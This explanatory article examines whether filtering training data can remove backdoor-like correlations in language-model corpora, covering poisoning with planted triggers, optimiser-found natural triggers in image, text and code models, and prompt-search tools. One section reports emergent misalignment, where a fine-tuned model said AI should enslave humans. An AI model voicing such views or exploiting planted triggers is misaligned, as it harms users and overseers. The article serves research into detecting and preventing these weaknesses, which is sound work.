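# Limits of training-data filtering: are backdoor-like correlations unavoidable in real-world text?

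## What are backdoor-like correlations and training-data filters?

A language model learns to produce text from a body of example text called its corpus. Large corpora often contain features that occur together for reasons unconnected with the task. For example, complaints to one company may all open with the same greeting, or exam questions may share a formatting habit. A model can learn such a correlation and act on it later, so that a harmless detail in a user's message triggers a behaviour nobody meant to teach. Security researchers call this pattern a backdoor when an attacker has planted it. A backdoor-like correlation is the same pattern arising in ordinary data without an attacker. Developers already filter their corpora heavily, but some critics hold that no amount of filtering will remove these correlations.

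### How a language model learns from a corpus

A model consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another through connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, the model repeatedly makes predictions, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody hand-codes the patterns that result. Any pattern that improves the predictions can therefore end up in the weights, and the procedure doesn't check whether the pattern reflects a reason or a coincidence.

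Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict general text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models whose data and code are public. These models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to prepare them for long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using sample answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that a program can check. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

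Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. The model has to learn when each behaviour applies, but Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that the data rarely specify this fully. If the prompts in a coding chunk happen to use unusually formal vocabulary, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

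### What default filtering removes

Filtering means deleting documents or examples by a rule, a classifier or a model's judgement. Curation is the wider term, and takes in adding, rewriting, balancing and mixing as well. For the web pages in the Olmo 3 corpus, Ettinger and colleagues give the count after each step:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 252.6 billion |
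| Blocklist of web addresses; rules on length, symbols, repetition and spam phrases; English only | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of long passages that recur across the corpus | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

A small classifier checks the language, and another assigns the quality score. The developers trained the second one to tell question-and-answer and chat collections from a sample of ordinary web text, so "quality" here means only how closely a page resembles those collections. They then rank pages within each of 24 topics, drop the bottom of the ranking and repeat the best pages up to seven times.

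Many pipelines add filters for offensive content. The simplest is a word blocklist, which discards any page that contains a listed term. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, cites the optional bad-words filter of the web corpus C4 as an example. Toxicity classifiers score the whole text instead. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a combination of blocked domains, blocked words, a pornography classifier and a toxicity classifier that the developers fine-tuned on labelled internet comments. Filters vary in strictness. The pipeline in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which produces a corpus of openly licensed text, also includes a quality classifier, but its threshold is so low that it removes only noise. Outsiders often cannot tell what a filter did. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that many developers barely describe their rules for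 removing "biased" text and report no test of how those rules affect the finished model.

Each of these steps either scores documents one at a time or compares them to find copies. A coupling between a cue and a behaviour is a pattern across many documents, each of which may be fluent, polite and unique, so default filtering does not test for it. Filtering can still change couplings by accident. Deleting a million copies of one boilerplate page weakens any coupling that page contributed to, while a classifier that favours chat-like text may strengthen others.

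### Spurious correlations, triggers and backdoors

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a feature and an outcome that does not hold for the reason the task intends. In the textbook case, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In the standard datasets for this task, words like "nobody" and "never" appear disproportionately in the contradictions. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* that models trained on those datasets answer "contradiction" whenever the input contains a negation word. The models do well on average because the test questions have the same correlation, but they do badly on the cases where it fails.

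In a backdoor, someone builds the link on purpose. The attacker poisons the corpus by adding data that will change what the model learns. In an example from He and colleagues, the attacker adds the nonsense word "mb" to favourable film reviews and relabels them as negative. The trained model rates ordinary reviews correctly but calls any review containing "mb" negative. A cue is any input feature that switches on a learned behaviour, and a trigger, such as "mb", is a cue that someone planted. Statistically, He and colleagues argue, the backdoor and the negation quirk are the same, because in both the probability of the label given the feature is far from the label's overall probability.

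A natural backdoor is backdoor-like behaviour in a model whose training data nobody poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, made an early systematic search and reported 315 of them in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Researchers don't all use the term in the same way. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), who study models of program code in *Securing Code Understanding*, reserve it for cues that the model learned from skewed data, such as a variable name that happens to go with one label. But researchers usually find these cues by running an optimiser to search for short strings that flip the model's answers, and a string can do that even if no pattern in the training data links it to those answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) allows for both origins, mistaken features that the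 model learned and brittleness. A data filter could have prevented only the weaknesses that came from the data, so a count of natural backdoors doesn't measure how often filtering failed.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on 1,000 old help-desk replies to customers who want refunds. The shop refuses in 200 of them, so P(refusal) = 0.20. Forty of the customers' messages contain an order number, and the shop refused 38 of those, so P(refusal | order number), the share of refusals among messages with an order number, is 38/40 = 0.95. Among the other 960 messages, the share is 162/960, or about 0.17.

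Luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap. He and colleagues measure such gaps with a z-score,

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the rate among examples with the cue, p the overall rate and n the number of examples with the cue. Here z = 0.75 / √(0.2 × 0.8 / 40), about 11.9. If order numbers and refusals had nothing to do with each other, a value above 3 would already be rare. The score is silent on why they go together, however. Perhaps customers only dig out the order number for an old purchase, and for old purchases the return period has run out. Then the age of the purchase is the reason for the refusal, and the order number just tends to be there when it happens. The counts would also look exactly the same if a disgruntled employee had written the 38 refusals to sabotage the model.

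A model trained on these replies might learn the shop's real rule, provided the messages mention dates. It might instead learn to refuse any message with an order number, which is simpler and wrong in only two cases out of 40. Or it might learn a blend, and rely on the order number when the date is missing. These are hard to tell apart on the old replies, since all of them predict the refusals fairly well. They become distinguishable when the shop adds a compulsory order-number field to its contact form, because a model that learned the shortcut starts turning away people who bought a kettle last week.

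The example also shows how filtering differs from curation. A filter could delete the 38 refusals, but the two remaining messages with an order number were both followed by a refund, which would create a small coupling in the opposite direction. Deleting all 40 would remove the coupling, but also everything a model could learn from the data about messages that contain order numbers. The shop could instead add 150 replies that grant a refund to a customer who gave an order number. The refusal rate for these customers would then be 38 in 190, or 0.20, close to the 0.17 for everyone else. A filter cannot add such counterexamples, which are training examples that show the cue without the unwanted behaviour.

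### Harm that spreads beyond the data

Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that doesn't resemble the training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about half. Fine-tuning on secure code had no similar effect, and neither, on the same tests, did fine-tuning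 on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the effect varies from question to question. It can also appear only when a prompt contains a planted trigger word or, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found, when a prompt merely resembles the bad data. Most of the datasets in this line of work are at least partly synthetic, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their test questions may not predict harm in practice. But a toxicity filter would have had no reason to remove the 6,000 coding answers, since none of them mentions enslaving anyone.

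### Two forms of the claim, and three questions

The claim that filtering cannot solve the problem has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that no filter can make any real corpus free of backdoor-like correlations. It would be disproved by a single real corpus from which some filter, however impractical, removed all such correlations without deleting the whole corpus. The weak form is that some harmful correlations will always get through the filters that developers actually use. It does not depend on how many harmless correlations remain or on what an ideal filter could do.

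Neither form proves the other. An argument for the strong form might rest entirely on harmless correlations, such as flour appearing with butter in recipes, and would then give no cause for concern. The weak form might hold only because developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of better filters, which include losing useful text. A filter strict enough to delete every odd or rare example would also delete the rare examples a model is supposed to learn from, and people who disagree about filtering often disagree about how much of that loss is acceptable.

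Sorting this out takes three separate questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Does the correlation exist in the data?** Counting answers this, as with the 38 refusals in 40, at least for features that somebody has thought to count.
- **Does the model learn it?** Here the corpus alone is not enough. The direct test is to give the finished model the same message with and without the order number and compare how often it refuses.
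- **Does it do harm?** That depends on what the cue switches on, how often real users supply it, and what happens to them when they do.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A model may fail to learn a strong correlation in its corpus because a better predictor was available, or it may learn one that only changes its tone. Inferring backward from a model's behavior to its training data is just as risky. Murray and colleagues report that some frontier models misread ordinary prompts, but an odd answer alone does not show whether a correlation in the training data caused it. The strong form of the claim depends only on the first question, while the weak form requires a yes to all three for the same correlation.

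## Must every large corpus contain spurious correlations?

People give three arguments for the strong claim that every large corpus must contain spurious correlations: coincidences must occur among so many features, speakers never use words evenly across the things they say, and a model could learn nothing from a dataset without any misleading correlations. These arguments show that correlations are unavoidable. It is much less clear how many of them are spurious, and most of the disagreement is about what "spurious" means.

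### Coincidences among a billion features

A corpus has more features than anyone could list. Words are features, and so are pairs of words, misspellings, names, greetings and layouts. Take m features that have nothing to do with some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and suppose that each occurs in exactly k documents. Let q be the behaviour's base rate, meaning the share of all documents that show it. If the documents are independent, the chance that all k documents with a given feature show the behaviour is q multiplied by itself k times. The expected number of features that match the behaviour perfectly by luck is therefore

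m × q^k.

For a billion features and a behaviour that half of all documents show, this gives:

| Documents containing each feature (k) | Expected perfect matches |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 977,000 |
| 20 | about 954 |
| 30 | about 1 |
| 40 | about 0.001 |

Expected counts add up even if the features overlap or depend on one another. A billion features is also plausible for a collection as large as the filtered web pages of Olmo 3. Imperfect couplings can mislead too. At k = 30, chance produces about one perfect match, but about 4,200 features that occur with the behaviour in at least 27 of their 30 documents.

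Statisticians know the effect from much smaller datasets. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates it with 60 observations of variables constructed to be independent. The highest correlation between the first variable and any other rises as the number of variables increases from 800 to 6,400, and a combination of four irrelevant variables can track the first one very closely.

The table makes the argument look stronger than it is in one respect, because most behaviours a developer would worry about are much rarer than one in two. At a base rate of 1%, a billion features yield about 1,000 perfect matches at k = 3, ten at k = 4 and probably none at k = 5. Chance alone therefore ties rare behaviours only to features that occur in a handful of documents. It has almost no effect on frequent features. If a feature occurs in a million documents and the base rate is one half, the share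 of those documents that show the behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and the highest share among a billion such features would be only about 50.3%.

Assuming that documents are independent causes an error in the opposite direction, so real corpora probably contain more coincidences than the formula predicts. Many web pages share an author, a site or a template. If thirty pages come from three sites, each with its own fixed convention, they amount to only three observations, and the chance of a perfect match is one in eight instead of one in a billion.

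Deleting documents is a poor way to remove spurious correlations because it can create new ones. Among a billion features that each occur in 11 documents, about 5.4 million match the behaviour in all but one of those documents. If a filter deletes the exception, the near match becomes a perfect one. Each document also contains many features, so deleting it changes the counts for all of the features in it.

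### What Ramsey theory adds

A particular corpus might contain no spurious correlations even when the expected count is above zero. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that such correlations are closer to certain. They use Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure must be before some pattern has to appear in it.

The standard example is a party of six, where either three guests all know each other or three are all strangers to each other. To see why, pick one guest. Of the other five, at least three know her or at least three are strangers to her. Suppose three know her. If any two of them know each other, those two and she all know each other, and if no two do, the three are all strangers to each other. The same argument works if three are strangers to her, with "know each other" and "strangers" swapped.

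A related theorem, by van der Waerden, states that for any pattern length and any finite number of symbols, every long enough string contains the same symbol that many times at equal distances. For example, the string 01100110 does not contain the same digit three times at equal distances. Adding a 0 to the end puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such a pattern. Calude and Longo conclude that every large enough database contains regularities due to its size alone, even one made by tossing coins.

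This proves less about text than it seems to, because the theorems do not identify which pattern will appear, and three equally spaced zeros do not predict a refusal. The guaranteed patterns are also small. The proven bound on the string length needed to guarantee a pattern is astronomical. The mathematician Ronald Graham conjectured a much lower bound, 2^(k²) for k equally spaced copies of a digit. If he is right, a string of 5.9 trillion digits, one for each token in the largest Olmo 3 pretraining set, must contain six such copies, but the bound does not guarantee seven.

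In *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2019) take any set of items in which each pair is either related or unrelated, as at the party, and count the trios whose three pairs are all related or all unrelated. Goodman's theorem guarantees at least two such trios among the 20 at a party of six, and the guaranteed share approaches one quarter as the set grows. A quarter is also the share expected if a fair coin decided every pair. Pawliuk and Waddell therefore treat only the excess over the guaranteed minimum as potentially meaningful.

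Calude and Longo also argue that most correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they show that nearly all long strings are random in the sense that no program can shorten them much. For example, the probability that a random string of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6% is below 10^-82. But any common compression program shrinks a long English text to less than half its size. A text corpus is therefore one of the very rare exceptions, and what holds for most possible strings need not hold for it. Calude and Longo were arguing against the journalist Chris Anderson, who had said in 2008 that with enough data correlation makes theory unnecessary, and their argument is good against that view. The only support it adds for the strong form of the claim is that no large dataset is entirely without pattern. The simple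 count above is more informative about cues and behaviours.

### Why frequent words correlate too

Frequent features may not correlate by chance, but in language they have other reasons to correlate. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, gives the example of shoppers buying cat food and shoe polish on the same trip. The two purchases have no obvious connection, but people may buy either product more often on Saturdays, in hot weather, or in towns. If any one of these factors affects both products, even weakly, the purchases are correlated, and a billion shopping trips would probably reveal the correlation even though a thousand would not. Kilgarriff argues that because people choose words for a purpose, two linguistic features are never completely unrelated, and a large enough corpus will nearly always show that they are related.

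He tested this on 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a collection of British English. He assigned the texts at random to two halves and compared how often each word occurred in them. If words fell into the halves independently, his measure of the difference would average 0.5. For the ten most frequent words, it averaged 18.76. The halves differed only by chance, but the average was high because words cluster within texts. One book about sailing, for example, adds hundreds of uses of "sail" to one half. A test that treats every word as a separate draw will therefore wrongly indicate a real difference between the halves.

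Kilgarriff concludes that a statistically significant link in a large corpus may be unimportant. Koplenig (2019) goes further and urges corpus linguists to abandon significance tests, because naturally occurring text does not satisfy the sampling assumptions behind them. That is also a reason to use the z-scores in this field to rank suspicious features rather than to infer exact probabilities.

### The case against every single word

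Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, make the most sweeping argument from language. They discuss datasets in which each text has a label, such as positive or negative for a film review. A competent reader, they argue, does not infer the label from one word. "Amazing" usually signals praise, but it can follow a "not", or the reviewer may be sarcastic. If a dataset is to test or teach understanding, no single word should therefore carry any information about the label. For every feature x_i and every label y, they require

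p(y | x_i) = 1/|Y|,

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, "amazing" would have to occur as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. Gardner and colleagues call tasks that satisfy this condition competency problems, and they call every departure from it spurious.

To find departures, they used the z-score from the refund example, with 1/|Y| in place of the overall rate. They computed it for all 28,000 words in SNLI, a standard dataset of sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Testing so many words would normally produce hundreds of false alarms, so they divided the permitted error rate of 1% by the number of words. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as an artifact if it appears with one label at least about 57% of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is only about 36%, compared with the 33% expected under the condition.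 A very large number of words exceeded the threshold, including "nobody", which nearly always appears with contradiction, but also "for" and "to", which appear somewhat more often with neutral.

Gardner and colleagues trace these artifacts to the people who write and select the examples. In their model, a writer draws an example from an ideal, balanced source. If it pairs a certain word with a certain label, say "amazing" with negative, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. Out of 200 examples with "amazing", half of them negative, 100 positive ones survive and 100 × (1 − r) negative ones. The share of positives becomes

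100 / (200 − 100r) = 1/(2 − r).

When r = 0, half of the examples that contain "amazing" are positive. The share rises to two thirds when r = 0.5 and to 100% when r = 1. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that annotation has a similar outcome, not that annotators think this way.

The result does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples from the same people does not reduce the bias. Gardner and colleagues add that larger datasets are more likely to contain artifacts. This is true under their definition, which counts a correlation as an artifact once the test can detect it. A bias of r = 0.02 moves the share of positives only to 50.5%, and the test is far more likely to detect that same bias in a million occurrences of the word than in a thousand. Hiring more annotators helps where their habits differ, because opposite habits cancel out, but it does not help with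 habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

Even a slight correlation, such as a word that goes with a label 36% of the time instead of 33%, may affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the high-scoring words. The experiment cannot show how much a slight correlation matters in a normal sentence, because one-word inputs are unnatural, as they admit, and the high-scoring groups mix slight correlations with extreme ones like that of "nobody".

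### Balanced for words, not for pairs

Suppose a developer managed to satisfy the condition for every word. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show with four phrases that this would not be enough:

| Training phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each sentiment, so no single word predicts the sentiment, but each pair of words determines it. A model could get a perfect score on the training phrases either by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs. On new phrases, a model that has memorised "very good" as positive will misjudge "not very good", and it can only guess at "good", which contains no pair it has seen. Gardner and colleagues distrust single words because context can reverse their meaning, and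 Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that context can also reverse the meaning of pairs and longer phrases.

The obvious remedy is to balance pairs too. Their second example shows what happens then. XOR is the function that returns 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they are the same. The four original rows below are balanced for single digits, and the added rows balance the pairs by giving each pair the opposite label as well:

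| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

Every pair of digits now occurs once with each label, so a model that looks only at the digits cannot learn to predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that balancing the pairs has removed all the information, but a model that also reads the star can still predict every label by reversing the answer whenever a star appears. The correlation has moved from pairs to triples, just as it moved from words to pairs in the four phrases. This process ends if a developer balances every combination of features up to the length of the longest document, because each complete text then appears equally often with every label and no model can learn anything.

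The two examples show that too little balancing leaves correlations that can mislead, and too much leaves no signal. They prove that no dataset can be informative and free of all correlations, but not that every informative dataset contains misleading ones. Among the four phrases, for example, the link between "not bad" and praise is a shortcut, but it is also what the phrase means, and a model that uses it is right far more often than wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep enough signal, and whether a balancing algorithm could find it. They also stress that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can make models generalise better, but they object to the hope that it can remove all of them.

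### Correlations that a model needs

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing all spurious correlations would be a mistake even if it were possible. Writers leave out most of what they mean. By one estimate that they cite, only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit, and readers supply the rest from what is usually true. A reader asked in 2022 who is president of the United States would have said Joe Biden. The right answer would have been Donald Trump if the conversation was about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of the television series *The West Wing*. A model that had seen every name equally often with the question would have no default answer. Common sense also relies on defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. A model that has learned only the defaults will get the exceptions wrong, but without any defaults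 it would usually have no basis for an answer.

Defaults can cause errors. Schwartz and Stanovsky mention people who assume that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because a country's largest city is often its capital. They also gave a sentiment model a sentence in which a reviewer reports, to their "great surprise", that a film was different from what they had expected, without saying whether the surprise was pleasant. The model called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, and methods for tracing its decision picked out "great" or "surprise" as among the most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't claim that this single example shows how common the problem is. They would prefer models that ask a question or abstain in such cases. They also exempt social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, from their defence of defaults, and think that developers have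 good reason to balance those.

The argument is a convincing objection to balancing when correlations reflect facts about the world, but it does not apply to accidents of data collection. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" is correlated with the contradiction label, and removing that correlation would lose nothing useful.

### Which correlations are spurious?

So the critics need a way to separate "cat" from "not bad". Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that counting can't do this. He imagines a tiny language in which every sentence consists of a food, then "is" or "isn't", then an adjective. Each sentence is either praise or a complaint, and a word can predict which for three different reasons.

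- **The food.** Perhaps reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. If 75% of sentences about pizza are praise, "pizza" predicts praise, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any sentence.
- **The verb.** Perhaps people use "isn't" more in complaints than in praise. "Isn't" then predicts a complaint, and replacing it with "is" does change the sentiment.
- **The adjective.** "Delicious" predicts praise unless people say "isn't delicious" in complaints as often as they say "is delicious" in praise.

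All three words are uninformative only if the foods are equally popular, half of all praise takes the form "isn't disappointing", and half of all complaints take the form "isn't delicious". People don't praise and complain in those proportions. Each further rule of grammar adds more conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that words that carry no information about the label will be "vanishingly rare" in any realistic language.

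Eisenstein agrees with Gardner and colleagues that these correlations exist, but they call the correlations for both "pizza" and "amazing" spurious, while he would reserve the term for "pizza". He asks whether the label would change if somebody changed the word and left the rest of the sentence alone. If it would not, a correlation between the word and the label is an artifact and is likely to fail elsewhere. Reviewers in another town might prefer sushi to pizza, but they would probably still use "delicious" as praise. The corpus alone cannot show which correlations are spurious, because the test depends on sentences that nobody wrote. Somebody who knows the task has to judge which words should not affect the label.

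In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) describe the relation between a feature and a label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when the feature is replaced with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question. The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in a sentence pair labelled as a contradiction often scores high on necessity, because removing it removes the contradiction, but low on sufficiency, because many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and concede that on a strict reading this arguably makes every feature in language spurious. The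 two kinds of feature still need different treatment. Balancing the data suits names like "Spielberg", which would be independent of the verdict in a fair sample. Balancing cannot make "not" irrelevant, and a model would be worse without using it, so the aim is to prevent the model from relying on "not" without using the rest of the sentence.

A backdoor-like correlation usually resembles the "Spielberg" example. The order number in the refund example should not affect the shop's decision, and a developer who has thought of order numbers can balance them. The strong form of the claim therefore depends on which features count. If the list of features is short and fixed in advance, the claim is false, because a developer with enough data can discard examples until every feature on the list is balanced. If anything may count as a feature, the claim is true of every corpus but uninteresting,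 because a document's complete text is then a feature that occurs once and always accompanies whatever behaviour that document shows. The features that matter recur often enough for a model to learn them but are too numerous or too odd for anyone to list. The coincidence argument and Kilgarriff's shoppers example both give good reason to expect many spurious correlations involving such features, but neither proves that every corpus contains them.

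### From labelled datasets to ordinary text

Most of these arguments concern labelled datasets, but pretraining text has no labels. The nearest equivalent is the next token. The condition of Gardner and colleagues would then literally require every token in the vocabulary to be equally likely after every word, which would make the text random. Eisenstein notes a milder version, in which the label has to be independent of each word, but text in which no word made any other more likely would still be words in random order. Correlations between words are what the model is supposed to learn in pretraining. The dilemma of Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore applies to pretraining in an extreme form, while the standard of Gardner and colleagues applies only if someone first picks a behaviour, such as refusing or switching to French, and treats it as the label.

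The coincidence argument is stronger for ordinary text than for SNLI, which has only three labels, because a behaviour in ordinary text can be almost anything. One could name a thousand behaviours that each occur in 1% of documents, and a billion features with k = 4 would then yield about 10,000 perfect matches, compared with ten for a single behaviour. Most of those would link an odd phrase to an equally odd habit of style.

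The account of annotator bias applies least well to web text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is linked to contradiction in data from paid crowdworkers but not in text written under more natural conditions. Crowdworkers who have to invent a contradiction quickly often just insert a "not", while people writing for their own purposes have no such task. Web text has its own sources of bias, such as templates and the habits of particular forums, but an artifact found in a labelled dataset may not appear there. Post-training data are closer to SNLI. Their writers, human or machine, follow instructions, and each chunk has a purpose that works much like a label, so shared habits can produce artifacts in the way Gardner and colleagues describe.

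There is also no agreed test for which correlations in unlabeled text are spurious. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) suggests treating encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles as separate environments, and having a model learn only the relationships that hold in all of them. This test would reject a quirk of one forum, but it would also reject many valid correlations, such as those that reflect a word's different meanings in medical papers and in gossip. It would also accept a spurious correlation that appears across the whole web.

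Schwartz and Stanovsky propose adding text to pretraining corpora rather than removing it, though they acknowledge that the size of these corpora makes editing them difficult. The added documents would contain negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models see words in contexts that reverse their usual meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest giving a pretrained model a few examples of a task instead of fine-tuning it on a large labelled dataset. The model would then see fewer annotation artifacts, but it would keep the correlations it learned in pretraining.

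## Do models trained on ordinary data learn these correlations?

Models trained on unpoisoned data do learn some of these correlations. Researchers look for them by constructing a string or image patch that reliably changes a trained model's answers, or by searching for ordinary prompts that the model misreads. Both methods find many failures, but tracing a failure to the training data is harder because most developers keep their data private. The best-documented connections come from Tülu 3, a family of language models whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the post-training data.

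### Triggers in clean image and text models

In 2022, Tao and colleagues took 20 kinds of backdoor that attackers can plant with poisoned data and looked for weaknesses of the same form in clean models. In the simplest kind, an attacker plants the backdoor by pasting a small patch onto some of the training pictures. Tao and colleagues didn't alter the training data. Instead, they used an optimiser to adjust the pixels of a patch until a trained classifier assigned as many pictures as possible to a chosen class, with a penalty that kept the patch small. VGG16, a standard classifier, assigned about 94% of 50,000 test images to the chosen class when they carried a patch covering 0.9% of the picture. The planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

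They found similar weaknesses in text models. The single word "tomatoes" could flip a downloaded sentiment model's classification of 90% of test film reviews. For each of 14 text classifiers, they found triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

Some of the 315 natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues count are hardly faults. One kind of trigger replaces half of an image with half of an image from another class. It succeeded 99.95% of the time on 20 classifiers of small images, which they find unsurprising because half of the new image does show the other class. By contrast, a trigger that subtly warps the lines in an image succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average and had no effective natural counterpart.

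Tao and colleagues name the dataset as the main cause. They built triggers that worked on three image classifiers, then tried them on five others with different designs but the same training images. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, as one would expect if all eight classifiers had learned the same quirks from the images. But the test did not include classifiers trained on other images for comparison, and it did not identify the quirks. It also covered only image models, so it does not explain why "tomatoes" works.

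### Variable names in models of code

Chen and colleagues (June 2026) tested for a link to particular words in the data. For each of 44 combinations of code-reading model, task and wrong answer, they used an optimiser to build a variable or function name that would push the model towards the wrong answer. For example, StarCoder correctly described a function as closing an item, but described it as opening a project after they changed the name "id" in the code to "jupyter_eid".

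The triggers' success rates varied widely. In a task that asked whether code contained a defect, the triggers flipped an average of 68% of UniXcoder's answers, 38% of CodeBERT's and 6% of CodeT5's. Planted backdoors succeeded almost every time in that task. In a task that involved describing code in words, the triggers' average success rates were 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder. All of these models are small or old, with at most 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate the code descriptions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and looked for triggers in the imitation. One of the three triggers that worked on the imitation also worked on GPT-3.5, in 12% of cases.

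To find the cause, the researchers calculated how often each word-like piece of code accompanied the target answer, and flagged pieces more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they checked this way contained at least one flagged piece. In code search, for instance, a made-up name ending in "filename" moved code up the results for queries about files. Code with the full name appeared on average 31% of the way down the list, compared with 41% after they removed "filename". Removing unflagged pieces usually made little difference.

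This is good evidence that the models learned the correlation. It was a reasonable one to learn, because code with a variable called "filename" usually does handle files. Similarly, the flagged pieces in the description task were forms of the target words, such as "close" and "read". The models went wrong by giving names more weight than what the code does. The correlation also explains only part of the effect, because the five most strongly correlated pieces worked only slightly better as triggers than five random ones. An optimised combination was much more effective, but a programmer is unlikely to type one by accident. Chen and colleagues point out that the pieces of their triggers occur in real code, but the combinations could still be rare.

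### Searching with ordinary prompts

Murray and colleagues (February 2026) look for failures on prompts that a user might plausibly write. Their search tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), only needs to send prompts and read the answers, so it works on commercial models. A researcher gives it a rubric that describes one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also needs a pool of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract these attributes from the training prompts of Tülu 3. The search then repeats four steps:

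1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them.
2. The model under test answers every prompt.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
4. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores so far and gives their attributes more weight in the next draw.

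In the first round, all attributes are equally likely. After that, the weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = Σ s_j × 1[a ∈ A_j],

where the sum runs over the prompts that SURF has kept, s_j is the score of prompt j, A_j is the set of attributes used to write it, and 1[a ∈ A_j] is 1 if a is in that set and 0 if not. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives the probability of drawing that attribute.

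Suppose SURF has kept three prompts. A yes-or-no question about arithmetic scored 90, a yes-or-no question about history scored 80, and an open question about history scored 30. If we count only these three attributes, "yes-or-no question" has a weight of 170 (90 + 80), "history" 110 (80 + 30) and "arithmetic" 90. The next round draws them with probabilities of 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24, so it will contain many more yes-or-no questions. A typical search runs for up to 20 rounds. Because each search settles on different attributes, Murray and colleagues usually run 15 in parallel.

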